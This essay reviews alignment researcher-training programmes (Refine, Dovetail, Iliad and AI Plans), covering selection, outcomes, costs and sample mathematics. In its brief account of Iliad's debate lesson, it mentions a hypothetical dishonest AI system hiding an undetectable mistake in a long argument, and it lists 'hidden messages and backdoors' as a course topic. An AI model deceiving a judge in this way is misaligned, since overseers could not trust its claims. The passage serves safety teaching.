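Shimi explained his reasons in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He wanted more "conceptual" researchers, his term for people who work mainly by argument and often need only basic mathematics. He did not think any existing approach to alignment was a full solution, so he wanted many more people to work on the problem from different angles.

He also drew on the history of science. In his reading, a lone genius seldom answers the hardest questions. Many people look at the problem in different ways, each finds some evidence, and someone may later combine it. Even a wrong proposal can contribute if others learn from how it fails. Shimi called such proposals productive mistakes.

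Shimi thought the existing routes into the field discouraged this variety. MATS and similar programmes placed newcomers under established researchers, and newcomers absorbed their mentors' basic picture of the problem. Someone trained by Vanessa Kosoy, for instance, would learn to think of an AI system as a learner choosing between plans, and might never ask whether that is the right place to start. People who avoided mentors struggled to get feedback, because they knew nobody who would read their work and the Alignment Forum offered little even to established researchers. He also thought many candidates wrongly believed they had to master the whole literature, advanced mathematics or machine learning before they could begin.

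Shimi acknowledged that mentorship has benefits, and a mentor's picture of the problem may be largely right. Refine was a bet that a few people could do without mentorship and find something a mentor would have missed.

### Three months without assigned mentors

Shimi selected first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", a phrase the investor Paul Graham uses for startup founders. He looked next for access to unusual ideas, and only then for an understanding of alignment. Previous experience in the field could help, but he worried that it might also limit what seemed worth trying.

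The first cohort ran from August to October 2022, initially in France and then at Conjecture's offices in London. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the programme. Participants received about $3,000 a month after tax, plus travel and housing, and did not have to work on Conjecture's research or Shimi's.

The five were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. None was British or American. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a great deal on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

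Before the programme began, participants read five posts by researchers who disagree about the nature of the alignment problem, including Paul Christiano and John Wentworth. They spent the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and how to gain knowledge about systems that do not exist yet. For the other ten weeks, each participant proposed an idea, discussed it with Shimi, wrote about it and tried again.

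Suppose a participant proposes that an AI system should ask permission before doing anything it can't undo. Shimi would ask what the proposal assumes (for example, that the system can recognise such actions), what is useful in it, and where it fails. One failure is that a system might do irreversible damage through a long series of steps, each of which it could have undone. If that suggests a new question, such as how to recognise a dangerous series, the participant works on it next. Otherwise, they write up the idea and begin another.

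Shimi called himself a generalist mentor, meaning someone who understands the problem well enough to criticise almost any approach but doesn't supervise a topic of his own. He needed senior theorists only at the end, which saved their time. Kosoy, Wentworth, Evan Hubinger, Steve Byrnes and Ramana Kumar each agreed to read the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them.

A generalist can find the hidden assumption in a proposal about irreversible actions, but would have more trouble with a proposal like Kosoy's, where the mistake may lie in a definition that only another specialist would question. Shimi also taught his own view of the problem in the opening weeks, so participants may have taken on fewer of an established researcher's assumptions and more of Shimi's.

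### None out of five

Shimi wrote in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that he had wanted to produce more researchers like Wentworth, Christiano, Kosoy, Hubinger and Byrnes, each with a radically different agenda. He scored the programme 0 out of 5 on that goal. Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still forming a bet, a fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (helping other people do research), and the fifth wanted more training before working on alignment directly. Shimi did not say which participant was which.

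Shimi also reported that every participant said in an exit survey that they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. He wrote that participants became more productive and met many researchers, and he expected most or all of them to make relevant contributions. The survey is weak evidence because only five people answered it, the programme had just paid and housed them, and they knew its organiser well.

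Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. Others were critical, but he gave the praise more weight because researchers in this field are usually negative. This is a generous reading of mixed reviews, and he did not publish the five senior theorists' individual judgements. He also noted that some participants had already been working in alignment, so they may have arrived with much of this understanding.

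The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, or about five each, helped by days set aside for writing. Shimi found some of the posts exciting. The forum's *Refine* page includes Bricman's ideas for tying a model's internal representations to human ones and for testing safety proposals against risk scenarios. Chin titled one of his posts "I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time", which fits the programme's focus on productive mistakes.

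Refine largely avoided PIBBSS's problem of unpublished work that summer by making writing part of every cycle. But posts take less effort than papers, and their number is weak evidence of whether any of them contained the start of a new agenda.

### What Shimi would have changed

Shimi blamed himself for not pursuing the target hard enough, starting with where he advertised. He had used websites and chat groups popular with the rationalist community around LessWrong and with effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The applicants were alike in many ways, and he thought there was no chance that a linguist or a sociologist would have applied. PIBBSS recruited more widely but still had trouble attracting social scientists.

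He also thought he should have insisted on four traits when choosing participants:

- They want to start conceptual alignment research as soon as possible.
- They can bear the emotional and material difficulties of working independently.
- They generate their own ideas.
- They can make mistakes and change their minds.

Most of the five did well on this list, but each needed to improve on at least one trait.

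The advice on advertising partly conflicts with the advice on selection. A sociologist who has never heard of alignment will rarely want to start working on it at once, so a programme that requires this eagerness will mostly admit people from the communities Shimi had already reached. Stricter selection would also reduce the programme's counterfactual effect, because someone with all four traits might become an independent researcher with only a grant and somewhere to live.

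Shimi's last criticism was of his teaching. Besides giving feedback, he had spent most of the sessions on two subjects from his own research. One was "epistemological vigilance", which means watching for assumptions that help in other sciences but fail in alignment, and the other was "unbounded atomic optimization", his name for the danger that alignment researchers face. He came to think that participants should first have done explicit exercises, such as writing out step by step how a piece of research would lead to safer AI. They should also have looked for flaws in existing accounts of alignment and taken a quick tour of the whole field.

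He wrote that all five developed a detailed understanding of the problem, but only late. Until then, he had to translate their ideas into a form relevant to alignment before he could help improve them. His first plan for Refine set aside about a month for discussing the problem and the existing approaches, but he had cut this introduction to two weeks by the time the cohort began.

More teaching would probably have made the participants' ideas more relevant, but it might also have made them less original, because an overview of the field introduces newcomers to the assumptions Shimi didn't want them to absorb too early. He may have hoped that presenting many approaches at once, and criticising each, would keep participants from adopting any single one. Refine never tried this, and it had no second cohort.

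### Whether it was the right target

Shimi had also become suspicious of the aim of creating new researchers, a more basic doubt that better advertising and teaching would not remove. He now thought the hard part of alignment was finding out what concretely needs to be done and who is best placed to do it. On this view, an organiser who trains researchers and leaves them to find this out passes the hard part to the next generation.

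He conceded that this can make sense. If dangerous AI is far off, early investment in people has time to compound, and even if it is near, someone with no ideas of their own may have nothing better to do. But Shimi had ideas, and his team at Conjecture was already studying why alignment is hard. He also believed he was worse at field-building than almost every other field-builder he knew.

Much of this argument is about how one person should spend his time, so it gives an organiser with different talents little reason to avoid running an incubator. His more general claim, that training postpones the real work, applies equally to MATS and PIBBSS, which he was glad to see grow. It is also hard to reconcile with his own case for Refine. If answers to hard questions usually emerge from many people trying different approaches, training more people may be a way of finding out what needs to be done.

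When Shimi conceived Refine, he knew of no programme that spent much time on conceptual alignment, and none that people outside America could attend in person. By November 2022 he thought MATS and PIBBSS met both needs. He had passed some of his ideas to the MATS organisers, including a reading list on the history of science, and expected them to teach participants about productive mistakes.

One reader replied that MATS was a poor substitute for Refine because it gave every participant a mentor and did not emphasise radically new agendas. Shimi answered that the main thing he didn't expect MATS to do was reach people with very different backgrounds, which PIBBSS might do. Another reader, who had been in the MATS pilot of 2021–22, remembered it as more open-ended than later cohorts. MATS was therefore moving further from Shimi's model at about the time he decided the field no longer needed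 Refine.

### What five people can show

Suppose that each participant in an incubator has the same probability p of meeting Shimi's target, and that one participant's success doesn't affect another's. The chance that all five miss it is

(1 − p)⁵

If p is one in ten, a cohort of five has a 59% chance of producing no successes. If p is one in five, the chance is still 33%. Shimi could name only a handful of researchers who met his standard, so a programme that produced one for every ten participants would be extraordinarily good. Even at that rate, an organiser would need 29 participants, or about six cohorts of this size, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

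Shimi also judged the programme very early for a kind of researcher who takes years to develop. In July he had quoted a passage from Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan* about people whose work shows no result for years and who look like failures until it does. He intended to remember this when he evaluated the programme, but the score he gave in November counted only what participants were doing a few weeks after it ended.

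The score depends heavily on the word "radically". Two of the five participants had their own research bets and a third was forming one, so a programme that aimed only to produce independent researchers could have claimed two successes, perhaps three. PIBBSS estimated a similar proportion of successes for its own first cohort, using a less strict test.

His account of what went wrong is more reliable than the score, because most of it doesn't depend on the outcomes. He knew where he had advertised and how he had spent the first weeks, and he had watched the participants work for three months. He was harder on his programme than organisers usually are, but he also wanted to return to his research, which may have made closing it easier.

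### The participants since 2022

Gietelink Oldenziel has become one of the main organisers of theoretical alignment research. He was on the founding team of Timaeus, a research group that studies neural networks using singular learning theory, and he made the suggestion that led to Simplex. In June 2024 he announced a conference on theoretical alignment called ILIAD. He has since helped announce two more, along with meetings on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University and a journal for alignment research.

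Gietelink Oldenziel is now executive director of Iliad, which began in May 2025 and had 15 to 20 full-time staff by August 2026, Iliad reported. By Shimi's measure his career would not count as a success, because he is known more for finding and connecting theorists than for a research agenda of his own. He may still have added more variety to alignment research than another independent researcher would have.

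Leake came closest to what Shimi had asked for by founding Orthogonal, a non-profit for agent foundations. Orthogonal's agenda has two parts. Researchers would write down a mathematical goal that would lead to a good world if a system pursued it, and they would separately design an AI that pursues any such goal it is given. The agenda starts from a complete story of how the world avoids disaster and works backwards to the research needed.

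This is an independent agenda with its own organisation. It is harder to say whether it is radically different, since Leake wrote that Orthogonal largely shared MIRI's view of the risk from AI. Refine had kept participants away from mentors with established agendas, but they could still read those mentors' work, and some had been doing so for years.

Linsefors continued to organise AI Safety Camp, and in 2024 announced a tenth camp and invited people to lead projects in it. Chin published a newcomer's guide to technical AI safety around the time Refine ended. The Alignment Forum's page records what he and Bricman wrote in 2022 but does not cover their later careers.

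The cohort's later work therefore includes at least one new agenda and a good deal of field-building. Refine was only partly responsible for this work. Two of the five already knew the field well when they arrived, and nobody tracked what the applicants Shimi rejected went on to do.

Iliad now lists "new incubated research bets" among its activities, which is nearly how Shimi described Refine. It puts them at the end of a longer sequence, after a four-week course and a three-month fellowship in which Iliad says fellows do mentored research.

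## Dovetail, a small paid fellowship in agent foundations

Alex Altair, an independent researcher in agent foundations, started Dovetail because his research agenda contained far more problems than he could ever work on himself. Refine, by contrast, asked newcomers to find their own agendas. Before he began supervising others, Altair dropped out of college twice and was a fellow at MIRI and a scholar at MATS. He wanted people to associate Dovetail with its agenda rather than with him.

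Dovetail is betting that researchers can turn the informal arguments about the danger of advanced AI into theorems. It is also betting that a system's safety depends largely on general features of its design, such as how closely it resembles an ideal agent, and that mathematicians can work out how these features affect safety without experimenting on current models.

### From a camp project to a fellowship

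Altair first led a team at AI Safety Camp in early 2024. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes the question they worked on, which was when a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. A table listing the best move for every chess position would play perfectly without planning, but it would be far too large to store, so perhaps any system of practical size that plays well has to plan. To prove something like this, the team had to define both agent-like behaviour and agent-like internal structure. The six members worked a few hours a week, and the camp ended before they found a version of the claim they could prove.

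In September 2024 Altair advertised a three-month fellowship of about 20 hours a week at $25 an hour, roughly what a graduate student earns. The Long-Term Future Fund had given him $60,000. Fourteen people applied. He interviewed four and accepted three. A member of the camp team who had kept working with him took a fourth place automatically. Besides Altair, Dovetail's *Contributors* lists two undergraduates, a master's student and Alfred Harwood, a physicist from the camp team who did his doctorate on feedback in quantum mechanics.

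Altair noticed that some applicants already belonged to the community around LessWrong and agent foundations, while others seemed to apply for anything connected with AI. He turned down people who were not really interested in agent foundations, whose interests were too far from his, or who didn't know enough mathematics.

Altair also turned down applicants who were much more advanced in mathematics than he was, because he thought he couldn't help them. He put his own level at about that of a second-year graduate student. This rule makes sense if a fellowship mainly offers supervision, but an experienced mathematician might have been content with a salary and a good problem, and could have checked the other fellows' proofs, which Altair soon found hard to do.

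### A thousand hours without a paper

By mid-February 2025, Altair had paid the four fellows about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of research. Each fellow worked about 250 hours, compared with 400 in a ten-week MATS cohort. He spent another $3,840 on a website, illustrations, copy-editing and a set of recorded talks. The fellows had worked fewer hours than he had budgeted, so he could afford to extend the fellowship by about four months.

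The fellows mainly produced posts on LessWrong. Four explained existing research, two contained original results that Altair called small, and two set out ideas that the fellows had not yet formalised. Altair encouraged the explanatory posts because he thinks most research is badly explained and because fellows find out what they don't understand by trying to explain it. He conceded that they might otherwise have spent the time on new results.

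None of the fellows published a paper. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair said the simplest reason was that they had no results to publish. He suspected that someone better at writing papers could have made some from the material, but thought reading them would mostly have wasted people's time. Outside experimental projects, he thought papers came quickly mainly when a leader with years of research behind them could hand out smaller pieces of that work. Agent foundations research seemed to him to need more than three months.

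He also partly blamed himself, because he knew of researchers who had produced the kind of result he wanted in that time. He was open to the idea that fellows would discover more, not just publish more, if they focused more on writing papers.

### Four projects and one supervisor

Altair estimated that bringing people up to speed takes about three months, which was the fellowship's entire original length. The same thing had happened at the camp. Newcomers to both had to learn the main ideas of AI safety, then those of agent foundations, and then how a particular piece of mathematics might apply to them.

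Dovetail (2025) gives a shorter figure, about six weeks, for people to get a sense of how the concepts relate to the research problems. The two figures may be closer than they look, because 250 hours is about six weeks of full-time work. But the camp team also needed most of three months, at only a few hours a week. Newcomers may keep catching up for as long as a programme lasts, in which case neither figure helps much in deciding how long a fellowship should be.

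Altair let the fellows choose the projects that interested them most, and all four chose different ones. They collaborated less as a result, and he could not keep up with the technical details of all four projects, even those he had suggested. The weekly group meetings were mostly check-ins, too brief for everyone to follow the others' work. Afterwards he thought some fellows would have been just as happy with other projects, so he could have put some of them on the same one. He also wished he had asked them to present their projects to one another a few weeks in.

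The fellows partly made up for this themselves. They began meeting to read papers and textbooks together. Altair set up a chat server and invited a few outside researchers, and the fellows used it so much that he stopped following every conversation.

Altair was unusually open about his own ability. He wrote, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result," but noted that he had won funding, that people had chosen to spend a lot of time in his groups, and that their anonymous feedback was almost entirely positive. However, he had repeatedly seen others attract money and followers without, in his opinion, making good use of them. He suspected that much of his value came from being in his mid-thirties, older than everyone he supervised, and from having worked at several companies.

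He concluded that he was a reasonably good fit for leading researchers and that perhaps he should do that instead of his own research. Encouragement and experience of working life probably help beginners, but they can't replace a supervisor who follows the mathematics.

### How Dovetail chose fellows in 2025 and 2026

ARIA, the British agency that also funds Vanessa Kosoy's group, paid for the next rounds. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the agency invited proposals in January and February 2025 for mathematical work on safe AI, offering £10,000 to £500,000 per project for up to two years. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail, led by Harwood, among the 15 projects the agency funded.

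Altair and Harwood now led the fellowship together. They planned for four to six fellows in 2025, working remotely between half and full time on a salary equivalent to £36,000 a year. The fellowship lasted ten weeks, and some fellows could stay for a year. Altair and Harwood saw the ten weeks as an extended trial and did not expect results by the end, although every fellow had to write something up.

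After an application form, selection had four steps:

1. A conversation of 20 minutes gave the organisers a first chance to tell people who wanted to do agent foundations from people who wanted any job in AI.
2. In an hour-long interview, the applicant and the organisers compared research interests and came up with possible projects. This tested whether their interests overlapped and whether the applicant could help to shape a vague problem.
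3. The applicant spent six to ten hours reading and thinking about those projects, then wrote a detailed proposal for £200. This tested whether they could make progress alone.
4. In a second hour-long interview, they went through the proposal together, so the organisers could see how the applicant explained and defended an idea.

None of these steps is a mathematics exam like Kosoy's. Altair and Harwood wanted applicants ready for graduate-level work, but said that nobody is an expert in agent foundations and that they were looking for "mathematical maturity" rather than particular knowledge. At 40 hours a week, the fellowship salary comes to about £17 an hour, so applicants earned more per hour for the proposal than fellows did. Paying for the proposal lets people without savings take it seriously.

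They had also relaxed the rule against people with too much expertise. Anyone with far more expertise than the two leaders could discuss whether joining would make sense for both sides. Harwood's doctorate may have contributed to the change, since two supervisors could now judge a project.

The 2026 round paid much better but allowed less flexibility. Dovetail (2026) offered £30 an hour, or £62,400 a year for full-time work, but ARIA's conditions required fellows to live in the UK and finish by mid-August. Applications closed on 17 May, and fellows had to start by 1 June. Since the organisers expected two weeks between the first interview and the start date, the latest applicants had barely a day to spare. This is probably why the organisers dropped the second long interview and based their decisions on the written proposal alone.

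Dovetail could promise an extension only if it found more money. This is a serious weakness because its leaders say fellows need six of the ten weeks to get oriented, and the plan in 2025 was for the best fellows to do most of their research after the ten weeks.

### The world-model theorem and its assumptions

The sample projects for 2025 included one on the theorem by Richens and colleagues that an observer can work out how an agent's world behaves from the agent's choices between goals. Altair and Harwood asked for a more plausible set of goals that would give the same result. Santiago Cifuentes became a fellow in November 2025 and worked on extending the theorem.

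Richens and colleagues assume a finite world with fixed rules, in which the agent can reach every state from every other. This last condition excludes irreversible events, such as a machine breaking for good or a person dying, and many of the disasters that worry alignment researchers are irreversible. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state, never randomises and stays within its failure rate δ on every goal up to a certain depth.

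A real agent may be good at most goals but fail completely at a few, so its failure rate in this strict sense is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues therefore tested the observer's method in a small random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, whatever the depth. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to pursue deeper goals. This suggests that the method works under weaker assumptions than the theorem's, at least in tiny worlds.

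### Agents that randomise

Many trained systems choose their actions partly at random, and such an agent might succeed without learning how its world works. An observer asks the maintenance robot from the first section to bet on how many of n attempts at a repair step will succeed. The robot moves left to bet on at most k successes and right to bet on more than k.

A robot that ignores the question and tosses a coin wins exactly half the time, whatever the step's true probability P. The best possible agent can at most win every time, so the coin-tosser always does at least half as well. Its failure rate is at most ½, but an observer can learn nothing from its choices.

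Cifuentes therefore assumes that δ is below ½. Such a robot must favour the likelier bet once the odds are clear enough. If δ is 0.2, for example, it must choose the likelier bet more than half the time whenever that bet has more than a 62.5% chance of winning. The observer poses each bet many times, sees which first move the robot makes more often, and estimates P from the value of k at which its preference changes, as before. For this estimate, P̂, Cifuentes proves that

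|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L / (3n) + 1/n, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

The agent must be competent at goals of depth 2n + 1. As δ approaches ½, L grows without limit, so the bound becomes useless. The table applies the old and new bounds to a step that succeeds half the time, with goals of depth 101, which means 50 attempts in Cifuentes's proof.

| Failure rate δ | Largest error if the agent never randomises | Largest error if it may randomise |
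|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | No bound |

An agent with a failure rate of zero must always choose the likelier bet, so randomising can't help it. The gap in the first row therefore comes entirely from the method of proof. The gaps in the lower rows partly reflect a real difference between agents that randomise and agents that don't. With δ at 0.2, an agent that never randomises must choose correctly once the likelier bet has about a 56% chance, whereas one that randomises can still favour the less likely bet until that chance reaches 62.5%. Cifuentes finds this natural, because randomised methods often need less understanding. For example, a simple randomised test can tell whether a number is prime, while the fast test that uses no randomness depends on much deeper mathematics.

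### Worlds the agent can't fully see

Now suppose the robot is blind. After placing its bet, it can move at random. Because it can reach every state from every other and has no deadline, it will eventually attempt the repair step n times by accident. Its chance of winning is then the same as a sighted robot's, and only the bet requires any knowledge. A blind robot that bets well must therefore know P, even if it never finds out where it is.

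Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive and explains that it depends on how he set up the problem. He defined the goals by the true state of the world, so the robot can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, a completely blind robot could do as well as possible while knowing nothing about P. A penalty for taking a long time might make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be a good plan. A blind robot would also struggle to learn to bet well unless someone who could see told it the results.

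Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, deal with the same gap differently, by assuming that an observer can restart the world, recreate the same history and question the agent again. They recover a model of what the agent will observe, rather than of the hidden states, if the agent is optimal on enough goals. Small errors in the restarts do little harm. A model of observations is the more natural kind of world model for an agent with limited senses, but recovering it this way requires restarts, which are easy in a simulator and usually impossible elsewhere.

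### Simpler goals

Cifuentes also simplified the goals, which was closer to what the organisers had asked for. A goal such as "exactly ten successes in 20 attempts" can be met by any of 184,756 alternative sequences. His goals have only two alternatives, a run of r successes or a run of s failures.

Suppose the repair step succeeds 20% of the time. Seven failures in a row have a probability of 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, so a perfect agent would rather bet on them than on a single success. Eight failures in a row have a probability of about 0.17, so it would rather bet on the single success. From these two choices alone, an observer can calculate that the success probability P lies between 0.188 and 0.203. For agents that never randomise, Cifuentes proves that the error eventually shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem.

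The drawback of this approach is that long runs are very unlikely. Here, 50 failures in a row would happen about once in 70,000 tries. An agent gets little practice at goals it almost never achieves, yet the theorem requires it to choose well between them. The original bets avoid this problem because the better option always wins at least half the time.

Researchers at Dovetail have also studied the more ordinary case of an agent that collects rewards for being in certain states. If the agent follows a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state, then with 20 states and five actions there are 5²⁰ possible rules. As long as the states don't all earn the same reward, each rule is best in an equal share of all possible worlds. Learning which rule is best therefore narrows down the possible worlds by a factor of 5²⁰, which is about 46 bits of information. A full description of a world this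 size needs 1,900 separate probabilities. The best rule for a single goal therefore provides very little information about the world, which helps to explain why Richens and colleagues needed agents that can pursue many goals.

### A paper in three months

Cifuentes presented his results in an open online talk on 31 January 2026 and released the paper a few days later, about three months after he joined. The first fellows had published nothing in their first three months. He started from a published theorem whose definitions others had already chosen, and he could reuse its method of proof for randomised agents. Magdalena Wache had a similar advantage at PIBBSS. Organisers who want papers from a short fellowship could look for problems like these, but this would leave out the harder work of choosing definitions.

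*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate environments for agents, cites the result. This is a modest sign of interest from other researchers, since authors often cite a theorem as background without using it.

Other fellows that winter took on broader subjects. Dovetail scheduled talks on the different meanings of "world model", whether rewards can express every goal, and when agents with finite memory must have some internal structure. Léo Cymbalista, a physics undergraduate, gave an introduction to computational mechanics based on an explanatory post, the kind of writing that had occupied much of the first cohort.

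## Iliad and other programmes that teach in groups

Dovetail's first fellows each worked on a separate project and spent much of their time learning the main ideas of AI safety and agent foundations. A class can teach these ideas to everyone at once. Iliad, which Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel directs, started a course called the Iliad Intensive in London in April 2026 for people who know plenty of mathematics but little about alignment. It grew out of a research residency that offered talks, a retreat and a mentor, but no course.

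### From a residency to two programmes

In late 2025 PIBBSS and Iliad invited mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists to spend six weeks working on alignment at LISA, the shared office in London. According to PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026*, the organisers planned to run the residency from 5 January to 13 February 2026. They wanted doctoral students, postdocs or people with equivalent experience, and offered $6,000 to $15,000 depending on seniority.

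Each resident was to finish with a research proposal. Iliad would then help them apply to foundations and government bodies for another 6 to 24 months of funding. A proposal is a sensible target for a six-week residency, because few people could enter a new field and prove much in that time, and an experienced mathematician already has a record that funders can judge.

The organisers listed 35 possible research directions and marked 20 as more developed, meaning that a resident might join an existing team. These included most of the directions on neural networks and learning. Residents would have to develop the other 15 themselves, including decision theory, preferences, and how one agent can delegate to another. Someone interested in agent foundations could therefore expect less help than someone interested in the mathematics of neural networks.

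Iliad called the residency a pilot and soon split it into two programmes, the Intensive for coursework and the Iliad Fellowship for mentored research. Applications for the first Intensive closed on 9 March, 24 days after the residency was due to end, so the organisers must have settled on the new format before they could know whether residents would win further funding. They said the Fellowship's three months would give people enough time for substantial research, which suggests they had found six weeks too short. Neither organisation seems to have published an account of what the residents produced.

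The Fellowship's first cohort was scheduled for June to August 2026, in collaboration with PIBBSS. The next cohort runs in London from 7 September to 4 December, and fellows receive $6,000 a month towards travel and housing. Fellows still develop a research proposal and get help finding 6 to 24 months of funding, according to an AI-generated listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

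Iliad (2026) then added three more cohorts of 11 to 14 weeks, starting in October, November and December, in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. It argued that people should enter the field as soon as possible because timelines are short. The same worry led MIRI to give up theory for policy. Iliad's argument is stronger if newcomers become useful within months, which is true of many experimenters but doubtful for theorists.

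### A month of mathematics

The Intensive normally lasts four weeks, with about six and a half hours of learning a day, or 130 hours in all. Iliad says it is like ARENA, a course that trains engineers for alignment research, but has more mathematics and less coding. Each day has its own subject and may include lectures, reading, discussion, exercises and coding. The organisers' early impression was that participants liked exercises, coding and a mixture of activities.

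Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026), in *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, released the lecture notes, problems and solutions from April.

| Part of the course | Days | Examples of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | What an AI system should be aligned with; learning a reward from human judgements |
| Learning | 5 | Why neural networks generalise; singular learning theory; tracing a model's behaviour to its training data |
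| Interpretability | 4 | Reverse-engineering networks; computational mechanics; when different agents form the same concepts |
| Agency | 4 | Reinforcement learning; AIXI; agent foundations; world models |
| Safety guarantees | 3 | Debate between AI systems; hidden messages and backdoors; proofs about networks |

The reinforcement learning day shows the kind of mathematics involved. Participants who choose the theory option prove results about the long-run value of a way of acting. Suppose a machine earns £1 on each day it works, and has a 10% chance of breaking for good before the next day. A pound tomorrow counts for 0.9 as much as a pound today. The value V of a working machine is today's pound plus the discounted chance of having a working machine tomorrow:

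V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V

This gives V = 1/0.19, or about 5.26. With many states, the solution is V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where R lists the rewards, P contains the transition probabilities and γ is the discount.

A computer can also find V by starting with any guess, putting it into the right-hand side and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to V. In this example, twenty rounds starting from zero give 5.19. Many convergence proofs in the subject use the same idea, so someone who has worked through one can follow the others. Participants who would rather program can implement the standard algorithms for small grid worlds instead.

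The day on debate goes from a proof to an unsolved problem. Suppose a program runs for a million steps, and an AI system claims to know its final state. A judge can check one step but not a million. A second system disputes the claim, so the first has to give the program's state halfway through. If the claimed final state is wrong, the error lies either before the halfway point or after it, and the second system says which. The first system then gives the state in the middle of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

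Participants prove a general version of this result. In an idealised debate, a judge with limited time can settle any question that a computer with limited memory could answer, however long the computer would take. They then study why real debates may fail. A dishonest system could present a long argument with a mistake that neither side can find, so the honest system could not say which half to examine. The day ends with a proposed remedy and a list of open problems, so a newcomer learns where the subject stands much faster than by reading papers in an arbitrary order.

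Agent foundations gets one day of its own, which covers coherence arguments (about when an agent must act as if it has consistent preferences), Löb's theorem, agents that build trusted successors, reasoning about unproved mathematics, updateless decision theory and the thermodynamics of optimisation. Each topic gets about an hour. One of Abram Demski's MATS fellows could spend the whole ten weeks on any of the first five. The day can give people enough vocabulary to read further and perhaps choose a subject, but little practice in working on one.

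### Who gets in and who teaches

Forty people applied for the April Intensive and 16 took part, a far larger share than at MATS. One person who had studied undergraduate calculus and probability, and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, was told by a member of the Iliad team that they would probably have got in. The team expected the admission standard to rise, and hoped eventually to have cohorts of 30 or more. Participants receive $5,000 for travel and housing, plus lunch and dinner on working days.

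Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) says that both autumn programmes will select applicants on their estimated mathematical strength. The Fellowship is harder to enter, since applicants generally need substantial research experience in a mathematical subject or must first do well in the Intensive. The organisers should learn more from watching someone solve problems and argue with other participants for four weeks than from an interview, so the Intensive also serves as an entrance test.

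About 20 people contributed to the April course, and fewer than that attended it. A first run therefore saves experts little time, but they save more when others reuse the material. Iliad scheduled five more Intensives between June and November. Dovetail also put the notes on the reading list for its latest fellowship, and according to a comment on the release, people there really liked them.

Lang and colleagues reported that the April participants liked the course and would recommend it, and that most thought it would be hard to find elsewhere. They also reported that the teaching was uneven and that some participants were not convinced by the choice of topics. The organisers collected this feedback and picked the testimonials, so it is better evidence of what needs fixing than of how much people learned. Nobody seems to have tested participants before and after the course, or compared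 their later research with that of people who learned from a mentor or from books.

The August Intensive was a special three-week version in Berkeley, timed to follow Iliad's annual conference. Iliad planned the conference as a five-day event for more than 100 people, who would propose and lead the sessions themselves. That format suits people who already have something to present, but newcomers might mistake a confident talk for a promising idea.

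### A volunteer programme without enough mentors

In 2025 the volunteer group AI Plans tried to teach more people with far less money. Kabir Kumar, who runs the group, and ten other volunteers organised the Moonshot Alignment Program, which ran online for five weeks. AI Plans told potential sponsors that it was "not mentor limited". The organisers wrote research guides, based on their own reading and on interviews with senior researchers including Vanessa Kosoy, instead of relying on a mentor for each project.

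Kumar's group also argued that mentors bring assumptions that narrow the research people attempt, much as Adam Shimi had when he started Refine. Yet the group's draft invitations to universities said that places were limited by the number of mentors. The guides may have reduced the need for mentors, but the organisers evidently still wanted them.

Participants could choose from five tracks. Two were theoretical and applied agent foundations. In the applied track, teams were to design new AI architectures based on existing theory. Kosoy hopes her own agenda will lead to something similar, but turning a theorem about agents into a working system is itself a research problem. The other three tracks covered architectures inspired by moral psychology and neuroscience, better ways of training models on human preferences, and projects that didn't fit elsewhere.

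The organisers expected ten hours of work a week. Teams would form and design experiments in the first week, build and test their methods in the next two, look for flaws in the fourth, and write up the results for an online poster session in the fifth. This plan is reasonable for people who already know the subject, but a newcomer to agent foundations would have had about ten hours to learn some theory, choose an approach and devise a test that could prove it wrong. Dovetail's first fellows had about five times as long as the whole programme and produced only small original results.

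AI Plans had received 298 applications before its programme's planned start on 2 August 2025. Its two earlier hackathons had each attracted more than 150 sign-ups, and the organisers said several teams from one of them had kept working together for over a month. They hoped at least two teams, or about ten people, would do the same after the longer programme. It is unclear whether the programme ran as planned, how many people finished, or what they produced. The applications show that people want to try this research, but applying takes much less effort than completing a programme.

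### What a class leaves to the student

A reader's objection to Iliad's published notes shows how hard it is to teach judgement about definitions. The notes included the standard argument that if an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can offer it a series of swaps that each look acceptable but together leave it worse off. The notes concluded that an agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it were maximising a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher for outcomes the agent prefers.

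The reader had written a post disputing this conclusion and was surprised to find it there without a reference to the dispute. The usual counterexample is an agent whose preferences have gaps. Suppose someone prefers a job in Paris at €50,000 to the same job at €49,000, but has no view about how either compares with a job in Rome. They might swap the better Paris job for the Rome job, then swap that for the worse Paris job, and lose €1,000.

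They can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already turned down. But no utility function describes their preferences, because it would have to give Rome the same number as each of the Paris jobs, and the two Paris jobs need different numbers.

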